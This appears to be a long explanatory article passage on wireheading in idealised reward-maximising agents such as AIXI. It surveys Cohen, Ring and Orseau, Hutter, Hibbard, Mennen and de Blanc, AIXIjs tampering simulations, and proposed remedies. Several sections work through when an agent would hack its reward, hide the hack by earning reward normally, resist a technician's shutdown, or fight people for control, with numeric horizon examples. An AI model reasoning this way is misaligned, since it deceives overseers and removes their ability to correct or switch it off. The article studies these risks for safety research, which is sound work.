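Whether the test is worth running depends on how much reward the agent would lose by running it. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1%, and honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per cycle. To be cautious, suppose also that the agent loses a whole cycle's reward by running the test if the distal model is right. If the proximal model is right, the agent gets 1 during the test and in every cycle afterwards. With 1,000 cycles ahead, it expects a total reward of 603.4 if it runs the test and 600 if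 it doesn't. Running the test gives a higher expected total if the agent has at least about 149 cycles left, so an agent that cares only about its next five rewards wouldn't run it.

This argument leaves out the people watching the agent. If they might see the sheet of paper and switch the agent off, the test puts its whole future reward at risk, and a longer future stops making the test more attractive. In the example, an agent with a very long future should run the test only if the chance of a shutdown is below about 0.7%. An agent that gave the proximal model a higher probability would accept a bigger risk. The argument therefore needs a test that people won't notice or won't mind.

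One of the interviewers suggested that the trainers could hold up the sheet of paper themselves during training and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some way of telling it, perhaps a button that marks a reward as invalid. The agent could then adopt the model that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This model fits the new data as well as the distal model does, but it is more complicated. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough complications of this kind could stop an agent from considering proximal models at all.

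### Six assumptions

In Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, which he wrote for a prize competition, he goes through the six assumptions behind the 2022 paper and says where each might fail. In plain terms they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about how an unfamiliar environment works.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and weighs the cost of new information against its benefits.
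3. It has no strong built-in bias against the proximal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four conditions give the agent a reason to interfere with its reward, and the last two make it likely to succeed against people who try to stop it. AIXI satisfies the first two by definition. Whether the other four hold depends on the prior and the environment.

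The interviewer raised an objection to the first assumption, drawing on blog posts by Alex Turner and others. Trainers may be like a breeder who picks the best of ten puppies from each litter. The puppies never learn that anyone is selecting them, so they have no reason to want to be selected. Likewise, training by reward might produce an agent that does what was rewarded without thinking about reward.

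Cohen answered with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games and gets 50 tries at each. To do well, it has to use the early tries to learn what raises the score, which means treating the score as evidence about what to aim for. An agent that can do this in a game could do the same with its reward elsewhere. Cohen concludes in his essay that nothing can become extremely good at collecting reward in general without trying to collect it.

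This is convincing for agents that have to learn from reward as they go, but less so for a system that learned one task in training and then stopped learning. Even the game player won't necessarily think about the computer that records the score. It could investigate where its score comes from and only ever consider answers such as "collecting coins". Whether it also considers the memory cell depends on the third assumption.

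Cohen agrees that the third assumption can fail, giving the example of an agent that has only ever seen chessboards. The hypothesis that the world is a chessboard and winning earns reward is far shorter than the hypothesis that the world is a planet with a computer that simulates chess, and a number in the computer's memory determines the reward. Under AIXI's weighting, if the program for the proximal model is seven bits longer than the one for the distal model, it gets 1/128 of the distal model's weight, which is close to the 1% in the example above. If it is 100 bits longer, it gets about 1/10³⁰ of that weight, and no realistic lifetime would be long enough to make the test worthwhile.

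An agent that already has a detailed model of cameras, computers and offices needs few extra bits to describe its own reward channel. Cohen expects most economically useful agents to have such a model. He grants that people can isolate some valuable problems from the real world, as Google DeepMind did with its protein-structure program AlphaFold. But at present a person has to spot those problems, and Cohen thinks a very advanced agent would be better at spotting them. Its operators would then have little reason to confine it to a toy world.

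The fourth assumption can fail if the agent looks only a few steps ahead, as in the five-reward case, or if it has stopped learning and so can't use the result of a test. Cohen thinks it will usually hold for other agents, because people would have to block every experiment with little downside that a cleverer agent could think of. He has designed agents that violate the second assumption by being pessimistic about the unknown, and the fifth by working in a sealed room. He has almost no doubts about the sixth.

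He also roughly estimated how likely these possibilities are for very advanced agents whose builders are not trying to avoid the problem, deliberately leaning towards optimism. He gave a 40% chance that the second assumption fails for at least 40% of such agents, and a 30% chance that the fourth fails for at least 30% of them. But he gave only a 10% chance that every such agent violates at least one of the six. He cares most about the last figure because he thinks a single exception could be enough for a catastrophe. These numbers are personal judgments, and someone who takes the chess example more seriously than he does could reasonably choose very different ones.

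### The blue tile

Nobody has built the agents in Cohen's argument, but programmers can give a very small approximation of AIXI a chance to tamper and see what it does. Aslanides built one for his thesis, which Hutter and Jan Leike supervised. His software, AIXIjs, runs in a web browser. The agent samples possible futures at random, up to a fixed number of cycles ahead, because it can't evaluate all of them as AIXI does.

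The agent lives in a maze on a square grid and looks for a dispenser, a tile that gives reward. For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a blue tile. If the agent steps on it, every later percept includes a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that the programming language can safely handle. The agent searches for the dispenser until the blue tile is within six moves, which is as far as it plans, and then heads straight for the blue tile. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action brings the same reward.

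The demonstration confirms that a program built to maximise reward will tamper if its model predicts more reward from tampering. But the agent went to the blue tile without having stepped on it before, so its model must already have included what the tile does. In Ring and Orseau's terms, Aslanides set *P* close to 1. He also made the reward for tampering far bigger than any available without it. If the dispenser gave a reward of 100, a reward of 10¹⁶ would be worth pursuing even with a one in a hundred trillion chance of getting it. The agent didn't have to discover the tile by experiment, as Cohen's agent must, and the maze contained nobody who would object.

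### Six ways to tamper

The blue tile changes the reward signal, the last link in the chain from the world to the agent. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) also covers the earlier links. A partially embedded agent can affect some of its own parts through its actions, whereas AIXI in its original form can affect only the environment. The paper's diagrams show what influences what and mark each part that an agent could alter to get more reward. The table illustrates the paper's six ways of doing this with a cleaning robot that gets more reward for a tidier room.

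| What the agent alters | What the robot might do | When this pays | Simulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrite the stored reward | Whatever the reward depends on | Yes |
| Reward function | Make the scoring rule give every room top marks | Whatever the reward depends on | Yes |
| Observation signal | Feed itself pictures of a tidy room | If the reward depends on observations | Yes |
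| Observation function | Change how its camera turns rooms into pictures | If the reward depends on observations | Yes |
| Belief | Edit its record of how tidy the room is | If the reward depends on beliefs | No |
| Belief update | Make its code treat any evidence as a sign of tidiness | If the reward depends on beliefs | No |

If a cleaning robot's reward came directly from the true state of the room, the robot would gain nothing by faking pictures of it. A real robot's reward has to depend on some observation of the room, which gives the robot a reason to fake what it observes. Making the reward depend on the robot's beliefs removes the most obvious trick, since closing its eyes wouldn't convince it that the dirt had gone. But a robot that can edit its own memory could write in whichever belief gives the highest reward. Majha and colleagues were unsure whether an agent that updates its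 beliefs by the rules of probability would still have a reason to do this, and they did not simulate it.

They did simulate the first four routes, using modified blue tiles in AIXIjs on grids from 7 to 20 squares wide. The agent took each route, as expected from the diagrams. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the chance to tamper, but those that planned far enough ahead tampered consistently. This is expected if tampering is a result of good planning, although here too the agents' models already included the tiles.

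Cohen doubts that the second route is a real danger for agents that plan with a model. He argues in the essay that if designers give an agent its reward function, it has no need to model that function as part of the world. Its model then doesn't include the possibility that its actions could change the function, so it won't try to change it. The simulation doesn't refute him, because a tile on the map rewrites the function, which puts that possibility into the agent's model. This makes it important for designers to know both what an agent's model includes and what its hardware allows.

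Majha and colleagues also tried to define wireheading by behaviour. They call an agent vulnerable to it if access to its own parts leads it to act differently from an agent that can affect only the outside world. They concede that this definition also covers some repairs that the agent's designers would welcome. A robot that cleans its camera lens changes how it observes the room, as does one that tapes a picture of a tidy room over the lens.

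## Would an agent that controls its reward be dangerous or idle?

Aslanides's agent did nothing useful or harmful after it reached the blue tile. Some people expect a superintelligent reward seeker to end up the same way. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reports a tongue-in-cheek tweet in which the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach claimed that no such AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". The theorem is named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Bach was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned that a superintelligence might fixate on a goal such as making paperclips.

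The opposite prediction is that the agent would be dangerous, because someone could undo its hack. An agent that has set its reward to the maximum still has to keep it there for its whole horizon, meaning all the future cycles that count in its calculations. People who might switch it off or take back the channel then become obstacles. Step 6 of the argument about AIXI, in which people lose their lives or their control over the future, depends on this prediction. Aslanides's maze can't settle which prediction is right, because nothing in it could reverse the tile's effect or stop the program, so the agent had no threat to guard against.

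The idle prediction looks right for simple systems. The essayist Tomasik (2014) gives the example of a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a light bulb forever. He expects simple reward learners to get stuck in such traps by accident and accomplish little. The robot has no model of the world with which to predict that the bulb will burn out. The rats that pursued brain stimulation over food and water similarly failed to foresee that starving would end the stimulation. The dispute is about agents that can foresee such outcomes.

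### An agent that can die

The agents in Ring and Orseau's first results lose nothing by using the delusion box, because nothing in the model can harm them. In the second half of the paper, they move the agent's program into the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An outside computer of unlimited speed runs whatever program is stored there. The agent can also propose changes to its own program as part of each action.

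They then define a survival agent, which gets 1 for every cycle in which its program is the original one and 0 otherwise, and has no other aim. They claim that the optimal reward seeker that already knows its environment and has a delusion box acts exactly like the optimal survival agent.

They argue for this in a special case with two restrictions. The environment can replace the agent's program with only one other, a "simpleton" that repeats the same action forever and sets the delusion box to output zeros, including a reward of 0. The reward seeker can also overwrite its reward without losing any information, since the rest of the percept can hold everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward.

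While its program is intact, the reward seeker can set the box to deliver a reward of 1, and an optimal agent will do so in every cycle. Once the simpleton takes over, the reward is 0. The reward seeker therefore gets 1 in exactly the cycles in which its program is intact, and so does the survival agent. Both agents look the same number of cycles ahead, so they choose the same actions.

The reward seeker can still see, so it can watch for danger while it collects the maximum reward. The goal seeker can't, because it blinds itself when it fakes success. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The prediction seeker is worse off, since watching for danger exposes it to inputs it may fail to predict. The knowledge seeker gains nothing from survival alone, but it also protects its program because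 it needs its intelligence to learn.

Ring and Orseau think the result applies more widely. They write that optimal reward seekers in the real world can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", and that a learning agent should come to behave similarly. They don't prove either claim, and the result in the special case depends heavily on the simpleton being the replacement program. If the replacement instead left the box set to 1, the reward seeker would lose nothing by being replaced, because it values its program only as a means of getting reward. The survival agent would still resist. Hutter expected AIXI to commit suicide if its upbringing had convinced it that death would bring maximal reward forever.

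The result also doesn't involve people. If people reliably maintain a machine that serves them and scrap one that doesn't, serving them may be the best way to survive. A survival agent can even be timid. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one cycle whenever it chooses a certain action. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never tries that action again, even if it has become harmless. Getting from survival to step 6 requires the further assumption that people threaten the agent more than a conflict with them would.

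### Does AIXI know that it can die?

The survival result doesn't carry over directly to AIXI, which can't represent itself. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that a reward maximiser with this limitation may never become superintelligent, because it can't protect or improve hardware that it doesn't model.

But an agent can treat people as obstacles without knowing that it can die. In an example from LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI*, a trainer tries to keep AIXI away from a cliff by punishing it more the closer it gets. AIXI notices that the trainer's hands move towards the punishment button just before each punishment. It suspects that there would be no punishments without the hands, and a good reasoner would test that. AIXI might therefore get rid of the trainer and then walk off the cliff.

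*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows how AIXI's existing formula can be interpreted as including an estimate of the agent's chance of dying. Some of the programs that fit AIXI's history stop producing percepts at some point, so the probabilities of all the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. The paper treats the shortfall as the probability of death. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, AIXI in effect gives itself a 10% chance of dying.

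On this reading, death is worth 0 in every later cycle, since no more rewards arrive. If rewards run from 0 to 1, nothing is worse than death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the scale runs from −1 to 0, and an agent that has seized control of its reward channel gets 0 per cycle, the same as if it were dead. It would then have no reason to stop people from switching it off, but no reason to work either. An honest agent that used to earn 0.7 per cycle would now earn −0.3, and would do better by destroying itself.

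### Hutter's comparison with hard drugs

Hutter warns on pages 238–239 of his 2005 book that agents may manipulate or threaten their teachers. He calls this a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause, and says it is not specific to AIXI because any intelligence superior to humans could manipulate them.

Hutter then considers an agent with no people to manipulate, such as one whose rewards serve its own survival. In that case, AIXI might hack the reward feedback directly. He thinks it would probably resist because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long term, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

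Hutter gave the same answers in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). In his survey of the field that year, he added a reference to Ring and Orseau's paper as a counterpoint to the answer about drugs. Even if he was right about drugs, this wouldn't make AIXI friendly, because when people supply the reward, an agent can control the reward channel by threatening them.

The comparison works best for a robot whose reward is its battery reading. Suppose it has 1,000 cycles left and honest behaviour earns 0.8 per cycle, or 800 in total. If it fakes a full battery and stops charging, it might get 1 per cycle for 50 cycles and then shut down, for a total of 50. Hutter's argument rules out this option. But the robot could also fake the reading and keep charging, guided by its other sensors, for a total of 1,000.

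A person who takes hard drugs can't easily do the equivalent, because the drugs damage the body and the judgment needed to look after it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* makes reward training depend on the intended task bringing more reward than the agent could get in any other way, a condition that fails for this robot.

AIXI also lacks some of the reasons people have to refuse drugs. Tomasik discusses a version of Robert Nozick's experience machine that would make people believe that they, their families and the world were perfectly happy. He argues that people would refuse to use it because they care about more than their own happiness. Their children would still need them, and they could no longer help from inside the machine. AIXI has no such reason to refuse, because its formula adds up only rewards.

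*A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*, an online discussion page, includes a similar explanation of why most people stay off drugs: addiction would change their motives in ways that go against their current preferences. It also summarises Daniel Dewey's 2011 argument that an agent dependent on human users for reward will try to replace them with a mechanism that gives rewards more reliably.

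Hacking can still lower expected reward if people notice it before the agent has secured the reward channel. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) concludes that an AI that foresaw this risk would wait until it had a workable plan to take over. Until then, it might earn rewards in the ordinary way only to avoid suspicion. It would also need electricity and spare parts for a very long time, which could give it a reason to control much of the economy. On this account, the long-term consequences that Hutter had in mind would lead the agent to delay the hack and prepare for it, rather than abstain as a person would.

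Hutter later reached a similar conclusion. He and Cohen wrote in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, that an agent rewarded for what its camera sees will never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera sees the number 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling people could damage the camera, and the agent can always reduce the risk by using more energy. Hutter and Cohen expect the agent to want all the usable energy on Earth for a fortress around its camera, which would leave none for people.

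More energy plausibly always helps the agent a little, but if it fought people for that energy, it could lose the reward it already has. Whether it would fight depends a great deal on how far ahead it looks.

### How the horizon changes the answer

Suppose an agent has seized its reward channel and gets a reward of 1 per cycle, starting now. In 20 cycles, a technician will switch the agent off for good. The table compares three discount factors, each applied once per cycle of delay.

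| Discount factor | Weight of a reward 20 cycles away | Value of the whole future without the technician | Value lost to the technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00000095 | 2 | 0.0000019 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 1,000 | 980 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent would give up about two-millionths of one cycle's reward to keep the technician out. With a factor of 0.999, it stands to lose 98% of everything it values, so almost any precaution is worth taking.

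How quickly these factors discount a reward in real time depends on the length of a cycle. At a factor of 0.999, a reward loses half its value after about 693 cycles, which is nearly two years if a cycle lasts a day and less than a second if it lasts a millisecond.

A long horizon also makes fighting more attractive. Suppose now that the agent doesn't discount future reward and can either stay quiet or try to overpower people at once. If it stays quiet, there is a 1% chance after each cycle that people discover the hack and switch the agent off. If it fights, it has a 50% chance of winning and being safe from then on, and otherwise it gets nothing. Staying quiet earns more on average over 10 cycles (about 9.6, against 5 for fighting), but less over 1,000 cycles (about 100, against 500). Fighting becomes the better choice at about 160 cycles.

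If the chance of discovery is only 0.01% per cycle, staying quiet for 1,000 cycles earns about 952, so the agent has no reason to fight. But the risk adds up, and beyond about 16,000 cycles fighting is better again. The example assumes that the risk never falls and that the agent's odds never improve. An agent that expected to grow stronger would do better to wait, which fits the patient takeover in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

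### Keeping the agent in its box

Yudkowsky remembered Hutter proposing an agent that relies on this effect. It would stay in its box unless it expected a disturbance within five seconds, and a takeover that needed a year of preparation would be worth practically nothing to it.

The main objection is that the same discount also makes useful long-term work worthless to the agent. If the trainers promise a reward for a new antibiotic next year, the agent has no more reason to develop the antibiotic than to take over the world. It could still do jobs that are rewarded within seconds, unless it had already found a way to press its own reward button.

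The proviso about disturbances is also a weakness. When someone reaches to unplug the agent, the threat falls within the five seconds, and the agent will use whatever means it has to stop them. A steep discount keeps it from preparing for this moment but gives it no reason to let the person go ahead. The design is safest when the agent has no powerful means available, so *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* combines a short horizon with a sealed room. In the 2022 paper behind the magic-box argument, Cohen and colleagues discuss this short-sightedness, known as myopia, as a possible remedy, but they have concerns about it.

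Ring and Orseau's reward seeker uses a sharp cut-off rather than a discount. It gives full weight to a fixed number of cycles ahead and none to later ones, and this window moves forward with the agent. If the window is 10 cycles long and the technician is 20 cycles away, the agent ignores him at first. Ten cycles later, he falls within the window, and the agent has good reason to stop him, although it may no longer have time.

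### Hackable reward as a safety valve

If agents that control their reward do become idle, an easily hacked reward might protect people. An AI on its way to superintelligence would become able to hack its reward, and would then have no need to become smarter. Research that makes rewards harder to hack could remove this safeguard, because the AI would have to grow more capable before it could hack its reward, and it might be far more dangerous by then.

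*The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay meant to present the most charitable case for idleness, uses Yudkowsky's smiley faces as an example. An AI could convert the solar system into tiny smiles, but feeding its cameras pictures of smiles or increasing the smile counter directly would be quicker and less risky. The essay claims more generally that any catastrophic way of raising a score has an easier and harmless alternative.

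The Lebowski theorem is a good argument about the agent's first move, but it doesn't show that the agent will stop there, because the agent can both hack its reward counter and guard it. One commenter asked whether the theorem's words "bother" and "harder" assume a lazy AI. AIXI isn't lazy, since its formula penalises effort only when the effort reduces its reward. The commenter added that an AI that only hacked its reward would run for a few more days before people turned it off, but one that first built a second AI to maximise the first one's reward could stay at the maximum until the sun burns out. The first AI could then be as idle as the theorem predicts, and people would be no safer.

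An agent that maximises expected reward has a reason not to edit its own predictions to make itself feel certain of surviving. A defender of the safety valve might reply that the agent could take this further shortcut and would then have no reason to guard anything. But a planning agent has to evaluate the edit before making it, using its current predictions. It predicts that the technician will still come and that, after the edit, it will do nothing to stop him. Yudkowsky's AI similarly had a reason not to raise its confidence in a subgoal from 90% to 100%.

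The safety valve could still work for an agent with a short horizon, or one that doesn't realise people might intervene. But its builders would have a machine that sits at maximum reward and does no work. They would probably switch it off and protect the next one's reward better, whether or not safety researchers helped them. The valve might delay a dangerous system, but only while builders tolerate a fault that makes their products useless.

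In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research proposes deliberately creating something similar to the safety valve. It suggests giving an AI a single motive that explains most of its reward hacking and is easy to satisfy, the desire to score well on the current task. The developer determines the score as a function of the AI's output, and there is no stored number for the AI to overwrite.

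A desire to score well on only the current task would not turn into a drive for survival, because the AI has nothing to protect once the task is over. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker also can't get more than 1 per cycle, but it always has later cycles to secure. If training instead made the AI want to score well on every future task, it would again have a reason to keep people from switching it off.

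## Can the goal be about the world instead of the input?

AIXI has a motive to tamper with its input because its goal depends only on that input. An agent with a world-based utility, a goal computed from the state of the world as its model represents it, would lack this motive. If it valued winning at chess, it would gain nothing from a false report of a win. The obvious fix is therefore to replace the reward in AIXI's formula with a world-based utility.

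Giving an AI a goal about the world is harder than it sounds, as Yudkowsky explained in a 2012 exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had asked whether people could build a "tool AI", which would work out the best way to achieve a purpose and describe it to its users without carrying it out. He had used AIXI to make the idea precise. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's formula can't express the purpose, because it scores sequences of percepts, and the reward is one part of a percept. A designer could replace the reward with any other function of the percepts, such as the number of blue pixels in the camera image, but AIXI would still be maximising something about its input. It could fill its camera's view with blue paper.

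AIXI does model the external world, but Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) describes that world as a "latent variable" for such an agent, included in its model only because it helps predict the agent's observations.

### Gliders

Yudkowsky proposed a test case much simpler than human welfare, based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally, regaining its shape every four steps. Yudkowsky asked how to specify an agent that lives in a universe like this and acts to make gliders. The agent may have unlimited computing power, but its designers may not fix in advance how it represents its universe.

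Without that last condition, the goal would be easy to write. If the designers knew that the agent would represent its universe as a grid, they could write a function that counts the gliders. But AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs with no common format. One program might store the state of every cell, while another might leave out the cells and treat each glider as a particle with a position and a direction, yet both could print the same percepts. A function that searches for the five-cell pattern would work on the first program but find nothing in the second.

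AIXI also predicts with a weighted sum over all the programs that fit its percepts so far, and never settles on one. Yudkowsky pointed out that some of these programs might describe atoms, others quantum fields, and others something no person would think of. The percepts they output are the only thing a designer can count on finding in all of them.

Karnofsky answered that ordinary software copes with this kind of problem. Google Maps works from limited inputs and doesn't think as people do, yet it makes useful predictions about the outside world and displays them in a form people understand. But its programmers decided beforehand that it would represent roads, so they know where in the program to find them. Yudkowsky's test case rules out choosing the program's concepts in advance, because an agent that can only think in its programmers' terms may be unable to discover that those terms are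 wrong. Yudkowsky expected more capable systems to be harder to understand, and mentioned a blend of 107 algorithms that won a competition to predict Netflix users' film ratings. Karnofsky suspected that its engineers had understood it quite well.

### Scoring the state instead of the signal

An agent can in principle have a goal about the world even though it knows the world only through its inputs, because it can use those inputs as evidence without caring about the inputs themselves. A doctor who wants a patient's fever to fall reads a thermometer but has no reason to cool the thermometer.

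Hibbard worked out a design along these lines in 2012 and called it a model-based utility function. The agent learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions. Its utility function takes the states of that model as input, and the agent chooses the plan that leads to the best states, judged by the utility function it has now. For a plan *a* and a history *h*, the two ways of scoring are, in simplified form:

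$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{x} P(x \mid h, a)\, r(x) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{world}}(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid h, a)\, u(s)$$

The formula on the left averages the reward *r* over the percepts *x* that might arrive. The one on the right averages the utility *u* over the states *s* that the world might end up in. With the formula on the right, the agent still uses the percepts in *h* to work out how probable each state is, but percepts have no value of their own.

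Suppose a chess agent is about to play two games against the same opponent. It knows two openings, and exactly one of them beats this opponent every time, but it doesn't know which. It learns the result of each game only from a score sensor, which it can rig beforehand to report a win whatever happens.

| | Expected reward (reported wins) | Expected utility (actual wins) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the sensor alone | 1.5 | 1.5 |
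| Rig the sensor | 2 | 1 |

With an accurate sensor, the agent has an even chance of picking the right opening for the first game. It repeats that opening if it wins and switches if it loses, so it wins 1.5 games on average. With a rigged sensor it can't learn from the first result, so it wins one game on average. An agent that maximises actual wins therefore leaves the sensor alone, while one that maximises reward rigs it.

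The agent that values wins even has a reason to protect the sensor, as long as it needs the sensor's information, because false reports would lose it half a game. If it could also see the board, rigging the sensor would neither help nor harm it.

An agent that judges plans by its current utility function also won't rewrite *u* to count every position as a win, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's AI would not overwrite its confidence in a subgoal. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compared this to how he avoids methamphetamine because it would stop him from valuing his health and his wife.

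Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, listed three conditions under which Hibbard's design avoids wireheading. The agent must have a utility function instead of a reward function, its designers must define that function in terms of its internal model of the environment, and it must have some foreknowledge of the environment. The need for foreknowledge brings back the glider problem, because designers can attach a utility to "checkmate" only if they know which part of the model stands for checkmate. They don't know this if the agent builds its model from nothing, as AIXI does.

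Hibbard accepted that his design needs an accurate model, but argued that an agent with an inaccurate one will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. His argument holds for errors that lead to bad predictions, which an agent has every reason to correct, but not for attaching the utility to the wrong part of an accurate model. In the magic-box example, a model can contain the number on the screen and the number the camera records, and the two always agree until something comes between the screen and the camera. If the designers attach the utility to the camera's number by mistake, the agent will predict everything correctly and still hold the sheet of paper in front of the camera.

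### The experience machine

In Nozick's experience machine (1974), someone floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain and believes they are writing a great novel. Nozick thought most people would not want to plug in for life, because they want to write the novel and the machine only offers the feeling of writing it.

AIXI has no such reason to refuse, but an agent whose utility depends on the state of the world can have one. It decides before it enters, using a model that predicts that entering would leave the novel unwritten and a body in a tank. It gives no weight to what it would believe once inside.

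Critics of Nozick's argument reply that people might refuse to enter the machine for other reasons, because they distrust it or don't want to leave the life they know. This objection matters if the thought experiment is meant to prove that pleasure isn't all people value, but much less for AI design, which requires only that an agent could consistently have the preference Nozick described.

The thought experiment also shows a limit of world-based goals. Someone who is already in the machine, and doesn't know it, has no reason to leave. In the same way, an agent that values actual wins won't deceive itself on purpose, but a broken sensor or a person who shows it a false scoreboard can still mislead it.

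### Mennen's utility over programs

Several people tried to give AIXI a goal about the world. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong writing as Anja compared AIXI to an agent that maximises the height of bars on a screen but can't connect them to any pattern in the world. She replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function that gives a value to each possible history of actions and observations. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) had already used a utility function based on the agent's complete sequence of perceptions.

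Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that Anja's function still gets its information about the world only from the agent's observations. The function also takes the agent's actions into account, so it could penalise those that look like tampering. But the agent would exploit any gap in the list of penalties, so the list would have to be perfect.

Mennen's alternative starts from the fact that, in AIXI's picture of the world, the environment's program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens. He therefore made utility a function of those two things. In the notation used earlier, with *u* for utility, his agent chooses

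$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} u(q, a_{1:m})\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

In Hutter's formula, the sum of rewards is outside the last sum, so all programs that print the same percepts get the same score. Mennen moved the score inside that sum, where it can differ from one program to the next. The two programs described earlier both predict a reward of +1, one because the agent wins its chess game and the other because the agent has altered the scoring code. Hutter's formula counts +1 for each, while Mennen's *u* can depend on the state of the simulated board and so give 1 to the win and 0 to the fake.

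Mennen concluded that this agent is in no danger of wireheading. He wrote that *u* only has to compute everything that happens in a program and rate how desirable it is. This is hard, because *u* has to recognise chess, or a happy person, in any program, including ones written in ways nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky's glider problem involves the same difficulty. Mennen's formula has a place for a goal about the world, which Hutter's lacks, but he didn't show how to write such a goal.

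Anja later gave a proof that an agent with a well-specified utility function won't build a delusion box. The proof assumes that the designers have identified every environment in which a box is possible and scored each one accordingly, so it has the same gap. In her own example of how they could fail, designers assign high values to whatever an agent would see and do while rescuing a princess, and the agent rescues one in Super Mario.

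A LessWrong commenter granted that Mennen's proposal works if the world is computable and the agent has the unlimited computing power that AIXI's definition requires. But a real agent is part of a world at least as complicated as itself, so none of the programs it uses as hypotheses will match the world exactly. Its *u* can therefore evaluate only approximations, which the agent has kept because they predict its input well, and they may not represent the things *u* is about.

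Suppose an agent is meant to look after everyone in an office building but has only a camera in the lobby. A full model of the building would include the people upstairs. A simpler model might treat the lift as a device that produces people at certain times of day, and it could predict the camera's images almost as well. If the agent uses the simpler model, *u* won't include anyone upstairs among the people to look after.

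AIXI itself has less of this problem. It ignores running time, so it has no reason to save effort by leaving people out. A program that applies the same laws everywhere may also be shorter than one that has to specify where the simulation stops. The objection applies most strongly to agents that people could build, because those agents have to leave out most of the world.

Like AIXI, Mennen's agent can't represent itself, so its *u* can't give a value to damage to its own code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they predict.

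### When the agent changes its model

Even if the designers solve the labelling problem for the model an agent starts with, a capable agent will replace that model when it finds a better one, and the new model may not contain the things the agent's goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and things that a model contains.

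His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent can now predict the world better, but it can't tell which predicted states it is supposed to prefer.

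AIXI never has ontological crises because its goal refers only to percepts, and the set of possible percepts stays the same when its models change. De Blanc recognised this solution but rejected it, because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward is only a proxy for those. Designers therefore have to choose between this stable goal and one that refers to what they care about only until the model changes.

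De Blanc's solution is to translate the new model into the old one. A function φ maps each state of the new model to a state of the old model, so the agent can value a new state *s* at *u*(φ(*s*)), the old utility of its translation. If the translation is uncertain, φ instead gives each old state a probability.

To choose φ, de Blanc looks for a translation that makes the two models behave as much alike as possible. If a state in the new model is translated into the old one, and the old model's prediction of an action's effect is translated back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations for the agent. De Blanc adds up all the mismatches, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and has a program search for the translations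 that minimize the total.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. After ten searches from random starting points, the best translation was:

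| Position in the new model | Translation into the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 0.5 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as most people would expect. The same translation gives a sensible answer for a harder goal that de Blanc didn't discuss. If the agent had wanted to stand in position 3 of the old corridor, one step from the right end, the new position 4 would have a utility of 1 and the new position 3 about 0.5. The agent would go to position 4, which is also one step from the right end.

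The corridor is a very easy case because the agent can recognise the place it wants to be by looking, and the two models differ by a single position. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and large models would need too much computation. He didn't try it on the quantum example. He suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

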